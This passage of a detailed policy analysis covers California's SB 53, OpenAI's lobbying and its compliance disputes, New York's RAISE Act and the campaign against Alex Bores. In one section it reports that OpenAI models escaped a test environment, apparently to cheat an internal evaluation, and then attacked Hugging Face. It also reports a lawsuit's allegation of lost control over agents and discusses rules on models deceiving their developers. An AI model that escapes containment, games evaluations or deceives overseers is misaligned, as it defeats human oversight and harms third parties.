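Supporters of SB 53 used the report to promote the bill. Wiener said his July amendments applied its recommendations, and the legislature wrote into the law that the experts had "recommended sound principles for policy". O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a law firm's note, also says the law reflects the report's findings. That is accurate for disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reports, but less so for outside evaluation, because legislators removed the audit requirement before the final vote.

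The report also helped the bill's opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the bill focused on large developers and ignored smaller ones whose models might be just as dangerous. The experts had warned against relying on a developer's size alone, and Newsom had said something similar in his veto message. But a small company that passes SB 53's compute threshold still has to report incidents, avoid misleading statements and publish the basic report. The objection was fair about the safety plan, which the small company would not have to write.

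In September 2025, Andreessen Horowitz returned to a constitutional argument it had used against SB 1047. Its policy head, Matt Perault, and its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that many state AI bills risked unlawfully burdening commerce between states. SB 53 is easier to defend on this point than SB 1047 was, since it mainly requires developers to disclose information and keep their commitments. But its definition of a developer still doesn't mention California, which leaves open the same question about companies in other states.

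### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last amendments and five days before the final vote. The company said it would prefer a federal law but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for one. It also argued that the bill would require disclosure of practices that Anthropic and its competitors already followed. Without a law, a developer under commercial pressure might quietly stop publishing its safety work.

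The endorsement was consistent with the changes Anthropic had sought to SB 1047 a year earlier. SB 53 adopts Anthropic's proposal that companies write their own plans but leaves out the more demanding part, liability after a catastrophe.

Anthropic published a model framework for legislators while they were debating the state bills. CSIS found that the framework lacked the security measures that every other text in its comparison contained. SB 53 requires a developer's plan to cover the security of unreleased model weights, so it would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic wrote the law.

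### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), wrote to Newsom on 11 August, while SB 53 was in the Assembly. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, he did not name the bill, but he asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified on both grounds, because it had just announced that it would sign the code and had already committed to letting the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate its models.

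Lehane argued that this would avoid duplication, because the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". He was right about the similarity, since all nine texts that CSIS compared, including the code and SB 53, call for a safety plan, risk assessment, safeguards and some public disclosure. CSIS also found that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. A developer that did everything in the code would have done most of the work needed to comply with SB 53.

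The code only partly overlaps with SB 53. It requires signatories to publish a summary of their safety plan only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, while SB 53 always requires publication, with limited redactions. An incident report to Brussels would not reach California's Office of Emergency Services. A CAISI agreement, which would have been enough by itself under the proposal, covers even less, since a company can let a federal agency test its models without publishing anything or protecting whistleblowers.

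The larger problem was that the proposal depended on signing, not on complying. Under the letter's wording, California would have had to treat a developer that signed the European code in 2025 as compliant even if it ignored its own safety plan in 2026. Even the blogger nomadsvagabonds, who attacked the letter as "regulatory arbitrage" in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, missed this and described the letter as asking for credit for *compliance* with other frameworks, which would have been a more reasonable request. The blogger also put "safe harbor" in quotation marks, although the phrase isn't in the letter.

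The final law contains a much narrower version of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then follow the federal standard instead, but if it fails to meet that standard, it breaks California law too. This option doesn't cover safety plans or European rules. OpenAI's letter may have influenced legislators, but the resemblance is weak evidence of that because other companies also wanted consistent rules.

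Duplication was also less of a burden than the letter implied. SB 53 lets a developer put its disclosures in a larger document, such as the system card that companies already publish with a new model. OpenAI itself later seems to have written one document for both sets of rules. The safety plan it published in May 2026 covers the same four risks that the European code specifies: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

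Lehane's remaining arguments applied less well to SB 53. He wrote that national bodies could carry out safety testing "that a state simply cannot do". That may be true, but the bill did not ask the state to test models. The version current that August would have required audits by outside auditors, not state officials, starting in 2030.

He also warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and opponents can sue to stop the project. Under SB 53, a developer doesn't need an agency's approval to release a model and can publish its report on the day of release. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for violations of the transparency rules. The comparison fits SB 1047 a little better, because that bill would have prohibited some releases.

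The letter asked for startups to be exempt from rules that large companies can bear more easily. The bill already had a revenue threshold of $100 million, which legislators raised to $500 million in September. Lehane's forecast that Chinese companies would gain from "inconsistent standards" is harder to test, because it depends on how much the rules slow American developers. They probably don't slow them much, since the law consists largely of practices that those developers had already adopted.

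### The subpoenas

OpenAI's letter described the company as "a non-profit". At the time, a nonprofit controlled a for-profit company that built and sold the models, and OpenAI was trying to change that structure. Elon Musk had sued to stop the restructuring, and Encode, one of SB 53's co-sponsors, had filed a brief in the case that also opposed it.

On 10 October 2025, eleven days after Newsom signed SB 53, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena from OpenAI. By his account, the company wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. It also demanded documents about SB 53. Calvin said that he had refused to hand over the messages, that Musk did not fund Encode, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics while they were negotiating the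 bill.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had involved itself in the case by supporting Musk. He said this raised fair questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was coordinating with Musk, and that subpoenas are a normal way to answer them. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the company's conduct did not look good.

The public evidence partly supports both men's claims about motive. Encode's brief gave OpenAI an ordinary reason to ask about money from Musk, but it does not explain the request for documents about SB 53, which had no obvious connection with whether OpenAI could restructure. That request is the best evidence for Calvin's account. But lawyers often ask for more than they need, and NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit groups critical of it, several of which had campaigned mainly on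 the restructuring. That pattern fits an effort to find, or perhaps to discourage, opponents of the restructuring better than it fits a plan aimed at SB 53, though only OpenAI's internal messages could confirm the motive.

### Holding OpenAI to its own plan

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires each large developer to publish a plan and follow it. Anyone can compare the plan with what the company does, whereas in 2024 critics and supporters were arguing over the wording of a bill. But each developer writes its own plan, and it has a reason to keep the wording vague because a precise promise is easier to break.

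The first accusation came within six weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, a small watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The watchdog's founder, Tyler Johnston, had also received a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the safety plan it had used for years. The Midas Project said that this rating required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

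OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the report released with the model. Calvin replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

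If the ambiguity was real, a court might well accept OpenAI's reading. But the company also told Nolan that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests, so its defence was weaker on the facts than on the wording. OpenAI could easily have avoided the argument, because SB 53 would have allowed it to rewrite the sentence before the release and publish the new version with a reason for the change.

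A second set of accusations, in September, was easier to check. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May. In it, OpenAI committed to assess each new model for the four risks that the framework shares with the European code, and to give the model a tier from one to three for each risk. The Midas Project found no tiers in the documents for the next three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

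OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched particular regulations. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. Readers could therefore see how OpenAI rated Astra's hacking abilities, but not on the scale in its plan. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

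Whether the missing tiers violate SB 53 depends on two duties. The law requires a developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its plan, along with the results, and to comply with the plan. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it may have kept the promise in its plan but failed to publish the results. If it never assigned them, it broke the promise. Harmful manipulation isn't among the catastrophic risks the law lists, so OpenAI may not have had to publish a summary for it, but it still had to do what its plan promised.

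The law does not specify how to count violations. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation and $12 million if each missing tier counted separately, so the financial stakes were small in either case.

### The Hugging Face attack and the state's lawsuit

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required, this time for models used inside the company.

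The attack also tested the law's rules on incident reports, which KQED described not quite accurately. KQED reported that developers must tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. But they must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even when nobody is hurt. KQED also reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That exclusion applies only to the rule on deceptive models, and it covers only evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour.

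The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). That does not sound like a test designed to provoke deception. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether breaking out of a test environment counts as deceiving the developer. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

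In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. These incidents would include "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls", in the wording quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A year earlier, the company had asked the state to accept developers' signing of rules written by others as a way to comply with its own.

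Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the safeguards might be needed anyway. The costs would affect startups only if the legislature extended SB 53's heavier requirements to them, since those apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article also quotes OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom as stating that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". That sentence isn't in the letter, though the letter makes the same point in other words.

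Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

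One likely reason is that SB 53 provides only for civil penalties when a developer breaks its transparency rules, while Bonta also wants a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models. SB 53 did not prevent him from seeking one, because it expressly preserves remedies under other laws. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state was seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties.

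OpenAI's published promises are still central to the case. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company assured the public that it tested models under strict control, "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company takes misalignment seriously, Barmann reported. That reply does not address whether OpenAI followed its own policies.

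## New York's RAISE Act: letters, adverts and the campaign against its sponsor

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, and it included SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. According to the bill-tracking site Open States, legislators amended it on 3 and 9 June and passed it on 12 June, but it did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until 9 December. In May and June, opponents wrote to legislators, who could still rewrite the bill. For the next six months, both sides focused on Hochul, who could demand changes before signing it.

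### What the legislature passed

The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP if the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered smaller models distilled from one of these if the computing power for distillation cost more than $5 million. The duties applied to any "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one such model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for them. Universities were exempt when doing academic research.

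Before deploying a model, a large developer had to write and publish a safety plan and put appropriate safeguards in place. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to retain them until five years after it stopped deploying the model. The aim was to prevent "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" and doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. A model that shut down a power grid on its own could have met this definition, but the same attack directed by a hacker probably would not have.

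The bill prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban did not depend on the developer's own tests, though Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes it as applying when those tests find such a risk. A developer that deployed a model after careless testing missed an obvious danger would also have broken the rule. "Deploy" also covered a company's own use of its model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation.

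Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The attorney general could seek a court order or a fine of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for later violations. The bill gave nobody else a right to sue.

### The May letters and the June amendments

Eight organisations, including NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, sent legislative leaders the first of the main opposition letters, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), on 12 May. A second letter followed on 29 May from one firm and 30 people, most of them venture capitalists. Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025) prints it with the signatures, ten of which are from Union Square Ventures.

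Both letters were about the March text, which the New York State Senate still publishes and which was tougher in several ways. It required an outside audit every year. The investors objected that hardly any qualified AI auditors existed and that the shortage would delay new models. They described the bill accurately, and their worry about its effect was reasonable.

The trade associations were less careful. They warned that the bill was "potentially requiring affirmative approval" before a developer could release or significantly update a model, but the March text required no approval. They also wrote that it tied fines to a company's "personnel headcount". The only fine connected with employees was up to $10,000 for each employee whom a developer punished for raising a safety concern, payable to that employee. A company with 5,000 staff that retaliated against one would have owed at most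 $10,000 for that violation.

The associations were right that other fines depended on spending on computing power. The maximum was 5 percent of the total cost of training the developer's frontier models for a first violation, and 15 percent for later ones. By 9 June legislators had replaced these percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which are the same amounts a developer that had spent $200 million would have faced before. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximum first fine would have fallen from $50 million to $10 million. For a newcomer that had spent just over $100 million, it would have doubled from about $5 million. The change therefore helped the largest companies most, although the associations had said they were worried about "upstart" developers.

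Legislators also dropped the audits, narrowed the developer's responsibility for other people's misuse, and limited the bill to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The associations had correctly complained that the March text, which had no geographic limit, reached developers with no connection to the state.

All these changes match objections in the letters, which suggests that the opposition had some effect. The evidence is weaker than for Anthropic's influence on SB 1047, because neither New York letter proposed replacement wording. Bores told Transformer that he had sent drafts to the leading AI companies well before introducing the bill and had received "very substantive engagement" from some groups. He complained that venture capital groups in California had declined to suggest edits and then paid to fight the bill. Legislators also removed the bill's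 whistleblower protections, though neither letter had asked for this.

The associations asked why a bill that treated large models as inherently dangerous should exempt Empire AI, the state's university computing project, and this objection went unanswered. The March text did not name Empire AI, but the same objection applied to its exemption for academic research, because a $150 million model trained at a university would be no safer than the same model trained by a company.

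### Would startups bear the burden?

The investors wrote that the bill would favour large corporations over "nimble, growing startups". Encode, the advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, listed this argument first among 12 "misleading" claims about the RAISE Act and replied that the bill applied only to "very large companies" and that small startups were "completely exempt".

Encode was much closer to the bill's text. The investors counted more than 2,000 AI startups in New York City and over $27 billion of funding for the city's AI companies since 2019. If all that money had gone to those startups, they would have received an average of about $13.5 million each, less than a seventh of the computing cost of one covered model. A few companies are much richer than the average, but even a startup that raised $500 million would have no duties if it built its products on other companies' models.

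The distillation clause was a more plausible threat to startups, but they had protection there too. If a startup spent $6 million distilling a covered model into a smaller one, the result would count as a frontier model. But the startup would not be a large developer until its total spending on such models passed $100 million, which would take 17 models at that price.

Even so, "very large companies" was the wrong description, because the bill covered developers according to how much they spent on computing power. A laboratory with 50 employees and no customers would have had the same duties as Google if it had trained a $150 million model. Transformer's possible example was Safe Superintelligence, led by Ilya Sutskever, which was thought to be doing large training runs without earning revenue. For a company like that, the investors' concern about a burden on newcomers was fair.

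### Would developers answer for every misuse?

The trade associations compared the bill to making a carmaker responsible for "every accident on the road". Like the similar comparison in the debate over SB 1047, this ignored the bill's definition of critical harm. For example, the bill would not have applied if a fraudster had used a model to cheat 30 pensioners.

But for large enough harms, the March text did apply broadly. It attributed harm by a third party to the developer if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". A model that saved a terrorist several months of reading might have met that test, even if its developer had taken every sensible precaution.

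The version that passed set three conditions instead. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm. The other person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a *probable* consequence of those activities. And the harm had to be one that a different design, better security or a better safety procedure could reasonably have prevented or limited. Suppose someone uses a model to help make a pathogen that kills 200 people. If the developer had no reason to think such misuse probable, the deaths would not count as critical harm under the bill, even if the developer knew it was possible.

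In a letter to legislative leaders on 10 June, the AI Alliance (2025) objected that these conditions rested on "untested concepts", such as whether a developer could reasonably foresee and prevent harm. No court had applied these concepts to a frontier model, but foreseeability has long been part of negligence law and was central to one of New York's most famous cases, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). The conditions also limited developers' responsibility, so the AI Alliance was objecting to wording that helped its members.

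The group was also wrong to say that the bill made developers liable for downstream harm alone. The attorney general could seek penalties only if a developer broke one of the bill's duties, and the main ones concerned unreasonable risk and appropriate safeguards. A developer that had met its duties would have owed nothing under the act after a disaster, though victims could still have sued under existing law.

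Encode's reply understated developers' duties by saying that the bill "only requires developers to report on how they are testing" for a narrow set of severe risks. The bill also required them to install safeguards, report incidents and hold back unreasonably risky models. Their safety plans had to cover testing for whether people could misuse the model, modify it or combine it with other software in ways that raised the risk of critical harm. This testing was demanding, but a much smaller task than predicting every misuse.

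### Would open-weight releases stop?

The AI Alliance predicted that the bill would probably be a "de facto ban" on publishing large open models in New York. The investors went further and wrote that it could make releasing open models impossible for "individual developers and smaller teams". That was false, because the bill applied only to developers who had spent over $100 million on computing power.

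Encode answered that the bill "contains no requirements that are incompatible with open source AI". It correctly noted that the cybersecurity rules covered only models within the developer's control. The bill also had no shutdown requirement, the part of SB 1047 that had caused most of the alarm about open models.

But the release ban could have affected open models. The definition of "deploy" included making a model available for others to modify, so a developer had to consider what people could do with the published weights. As under SB 1047, the developer of a dangerous model might therefore have been allowed to sell access to it but not to publish it. Encode was right about most models, or perhaps all those that existed in 2025, but it was too confident about future ones.

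The AI Alliance's prediction also depended on developers finding the risk of publishing too uncertain and then forbidding New York companies to use their open models. This was possible, since Meta had already kept some models out of Europe, but the group gave no example of a developer that planned to do so in New York. The group also argued that the compute threshold was obsolete because smaller models were catching up with the largest ones. That is a fair criticism, but it weakens the group's forecast, because more developers could then publish good open models without using enough computing power to come under the bill.

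### The supporters' claims and the 84 percent poll

Encode's list also includes several opinions about policy, such as the view that laws should target people who misuse AI instead of developers. Encode gave reasons to reject that view, but calling it "misleading" implied that opponents had got a fact wrong.

Encode also wrote that the bill concerned harms "in a single incident", a condition that appeared in neither the March nor the June text. Encode correctly said that the bill created no new agency and had none of SB 1047's duties for data centre owners. But it rejected the comparison with SB 1047 without mentioning that both bills banned unreasonably risky releases, the similarity that mattered most to opponents.

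When the bill passed, Gounardes said in a statement published by the New York State Senate that it "ensures no one has an incentive to cut corners". A fine of this size could not ensure that, because $10 million is about nine hours' revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year. Bores's account of companies' behaviour varied. He had written that the act would "not require many changes" from what most of them were doing, but he told Transformer that companies weren't doing the right safety checks and had released models without public safety reports. These statements could both be true if a few companies were responsible for most of the failures, but the second is a better argument for a law.

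Supporters' favourite figure came from *NEW POLL*, in which Shelter (2025) reported that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the act and 8 percent opposed it. His firm, Beacon Research, had polled 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May. Empire Report ran the article as sponsored content on 9 June, three days before the vote. The article does not name a client for the poll or give the exact question.

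Without the poll question, nobody can tell how much of the support depended on its wording. Shelter's description of the act mentions tests for catastrophic risks, "like disruptions to our power grid", and safeguards if the tests find a serious threat. It leaves out the fines, the audits then in the bill, and every argument against it. Few people can have read the bill itself. If respondents heard a similar description, the 84 percent measures approval of testing dangerous products before release, which most people would probably support whatever they thought of this bill.

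The breakdown by race is also hard to reconcile with the total. Shelter reported support of 90 percent among white voters, 97 percent among Black voters and 79 percent among Hispanic voters. If the sample was 60 percent white, 15 percent Black and 15 percent Hispanic, the total implies that only about 36 percent of everyone else supported the act. That is possible, but so large a gap deserved a comment. The regional figures, between 82 and 87 percent, fit the total well.

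The poll was therefore decent evidence that the idea was popular, but it offered little evidence of support for the detailed text. Transformer nevertheless repeated that "84% of New Yorkers back the legislation", without mentioning registered voters or how the pollster had described the bill. The poll also predated the June amendments, so respondents had not been asked about the version on Hochul's desk.

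### Adverts, form letters and the parents' letter

The American Innovators Network, an industry group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, paid for much of the visible campaign against the bill. Transformer found from state records that the group had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. In one contract, the firm J Strategies promised "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to speak up and organising online petitions.

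The group also bought adverts aimed at voters. It spent almost $60,000 on Google adverts about the RAISE Act, which were shown more than 6 million times from late June. On Facebook it spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 from the start of June to early August, for about 2 million showings. The adverts reached fewer people than these totals because one person can see the same advert many times.

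Some of the Facebook adverts called the act bad for startups and offered a form letter to send to the governor. Supporters circulated a form letter too. On X, adverts warned that "overregulation could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs". Transformer's report gives no estimate behind this forecast. Adverts that began on 23 November, quoted in The Verge's *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, claimed that the act would slow down a technology "ecosystem" that supports 400,000 jobs. As in Encina's study of SB 1047, the figure gives the size of an industry and doesn't indicate how many jobs would be lost under the law.

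Bores accused opponents of trying to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money". But the Google adverts started after the legislature had voted, so they were aimed at Hochul's decision. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked her directly to veto the bill. NetChoice objected to vague standards and heavy penalties, and argued that forcing companies to publish information might violate the First Amendment. According to Transformer, Chamber of Progress wrote that the bill had no clear rationale or demonstrated urgency.

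On 12 December, three days after the bill reached Hochul, more than 150 parents asked her to sign it as passed. Some had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots and social media. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, organised the letter with ParentsTogether.

The parents' main example misdescribed the bill. They wrote that it would stop a company from releasing a model with a "catastrophic failure mode", such as one that "encourages self-harm in minors", until it fixed the problem. A chatbot that encouraged one child to self-harm would have fallen far outside the bill's definition of critical harm. The ban could have applied only if the model created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The letter's other two examples, help with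 biological weapons and evading safety checks, were much closer to the bill's purpose.

The parents also wrote that companies would have to report dangerous failures to the attorney general before release. The bill required companies to report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it, whether or not the model was public. The parents described the covered companies as spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but the threshold was $100 million in total. These two errors were small, but the earlier error about self-harm concerned the signatories' strongest reason for writing, and a parent who relied on the letter would have expected protection that the bill did not offer.

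### Hochul's rewrite

Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. She signed on the condition that legislators would replace most of the act's text. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote her explanation that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". NetChoice had also complained of vague standards, but Hochul rejected its request for a veto.

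The replacement, which the New York State Senate publishes as Assembly bill 9449, repealed the text passed in June and substituted one modelled on SB 53. The definition of a frontier model in the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) differs only slightly from the one in the New York text.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Developers of a model above 10^26 FLOP with over $500 million in annual revenue |
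| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No rule |
| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe how the developer handles ten topics |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
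| Who receives the reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The new revenue threshold helps well-funded laboratories that do not sell much. A company that had spent $200 million on training but earned nothing would have had every duty under the June text. Under the rewrite, as under SB 53, it has only the lighter duties and needs no safety plan. The attorney general can seek fines only from developers above the threshold, and the clause that grants this power no longer provides for court orders.

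Berman and Oberfield report that strong efforts to extend the reporting deadline to as many as 15 days, as in California, failed. The 72-hour deadline survived, but it now covers fewer events. The June text required a developer to report the theft of its model weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the rewrite, a theft counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, by which time the warning may be too late to be of much use. The rewrite does copy SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers, which can require a report even if nobody is injured.

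In another respect, the rewrite is stricter than the bill that passed. The June text created no new agency, as both Encode and the parents had stressed, but the rewrite sets up a dedicated office funded by fees on large developers. These companies may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have paid their share and filed a statement with the office naming their major owners. This registration requirement falls short of the "affirmative approval" that the trade associations had warned about in May, but it is closer to it than anything in the version they attacked.

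Berman and Oberfield concluded that the New York law does not go substantively further than California's SB 53. They are right about safety plans and fines, but New York sets a much shorter deadline for reporting most incidents, and its office and filing rules have no equivalent among SB 53's main duties. They also described a clause that lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm as a concession by Hochul, but the June text already contained almost the same clause.

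The trade groups wanted a veto and the parents wanted the bill signed unchanged, but Hochul did neither. Opponents did better on substance, since the release ban was dropped and the maximum fines fell by 90 percent. SB 53 probably mattered at least as much as their campaign, because it gave Hochul a finished text that another large state had already adopted. Copying it also answered the complaint that each state would have different rules.

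### The super PAC and Alex Bores

By the time Hochul signed the act, the dispute had moved into a congressional election. Bores was running in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes state AI laws, targeted him. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate. Leading the Future had pledged $100 million for the 2026 midterms, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

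The money came through an affiliate, Think Big, which spent nearly $120,000 on a first attack advert in December and $326,000 on a second in January. The second cost more than all the adverts that Transformer had found against the RAISE Act itself. It linked Bores to deportations, an accusation that could be very damaging in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Bores had worked for Palantir, a data company that holds a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. The advert claimed that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations".

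The advert had some factual basis. City & State had reported that Bores's time at Palantir overlapped with the ICE contract, so he did earn a salary from a company that was working for the agency. But the advert also said that he had built and sold ICE's technology himself. Bores denied ever working on the contract. He said he had worked on a different one, with the Department of Justice, and had declined to include immigration work in it. His campaign added that a database system named in a 2018 patent of his was for reading banks' loan records, and that Palantir had not used it for ICE.

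The advert's sponsors offered no public evidence for the personal part of their accusation, which Bores's lawyers could not easily disprove. After Bores objected, Josh Vlasto, who works with both Leading the Future and Think Big, called on Bores to disclose which products he had worked on and whether Palantir had used them in its relationship with ICE. Vlasto may have meant the demand mainly to keep the subject in the news, but it suggests that Think Big did not know the answer and that the advert stated as fact something its makers had not established.

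Two current and three former Palantir employees told Fast Company that the adverts were opportunistic, and some thought the adverts misrepresented Bores's record, according to a summary of the article *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*. Former colleagues may be biased, and it is unclear from the summary whether any of them had worked on the same projects as Bores.

In late January, Bores's campaign called the statements "false and defamatory" in a cease-and-desist letter to Think Big, and also sent letters to television stations. American stations may not censor a candidate's own adverts, but they can refuse a super PAC's, so a letter can sometimes get one off the air. The campaign complained that Think Big had bought the airtime too late on a Friday for stations to react over the weekend. Think Big did not back down, and City & State could not find out whether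 any station planned to drop the advert.

Bores's side accused the super PAC of hypocrisy because Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was reportedly one of Leading the Future's backers. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the group's Republican affiliate, not to Think Big. That may be accurate, but both are affiliates of Leading the Future. The dispute over Lonsdale's donations does not bear on whether the advert was true.

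Bores said he left Palantir in 2019 because of its work for ICE, and he made this a central part of his campaign. City & State noted that the controversy over that work had begun well before he left. The timing makes his decision look less immediate than a campaign slogan can suggest, but it doesn't disprove his explanation, since people often take time to resign.

Bloomberg Government (2026) reported that adverts critical of Bores had cost more than $1 million by 13 February. In June, Bores put the figure at $10 million in an article for The Nation. If that total is right, about nine-tenths of the money was spent after mid-February. But Bores, as a candidate, had a reason to make his opponents look as rich as possible. He had been using their attacks from the start, and in November he had thanked the super PAC for drawing attention to AI regulation.

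Groups supporting Bores also spent money. *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026) reported that a new group, Guardrails Alliance, had raised $5 million and bought its first adverts for Bores on 18 June, five days before the primary. The $5 million was the group's total funds, so it may have spent much less on this race.

Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, as CBS News projected in *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). The result cannot show whether the adverts decided the race, because nearly a dozen candidates ran and City & State had expected voters to focus on how each would oppose President Trump. It is even weaker evidence of what voters thought about AI laws, since the best-documented advert attacked Bores over deportations.

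Bores's defeat could not change the RAISE Act, which was already law. He had argued that the race would be a signal to other politicians deciding whether to take on the AI industry. His loss did not stop Governor Pritzker of Illinois, who 13 days after the primary signed a law with the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Bores has since founded an organisation called Who Decides, and in December 2026 he was still campaigning on AI safety, according to *Palantir INSIDER Turns Against Big Tech as AI Industry SPENDS BIG* (Legal AF, 2026).

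## The claim of 1,000 state AI bills and the push to override state law

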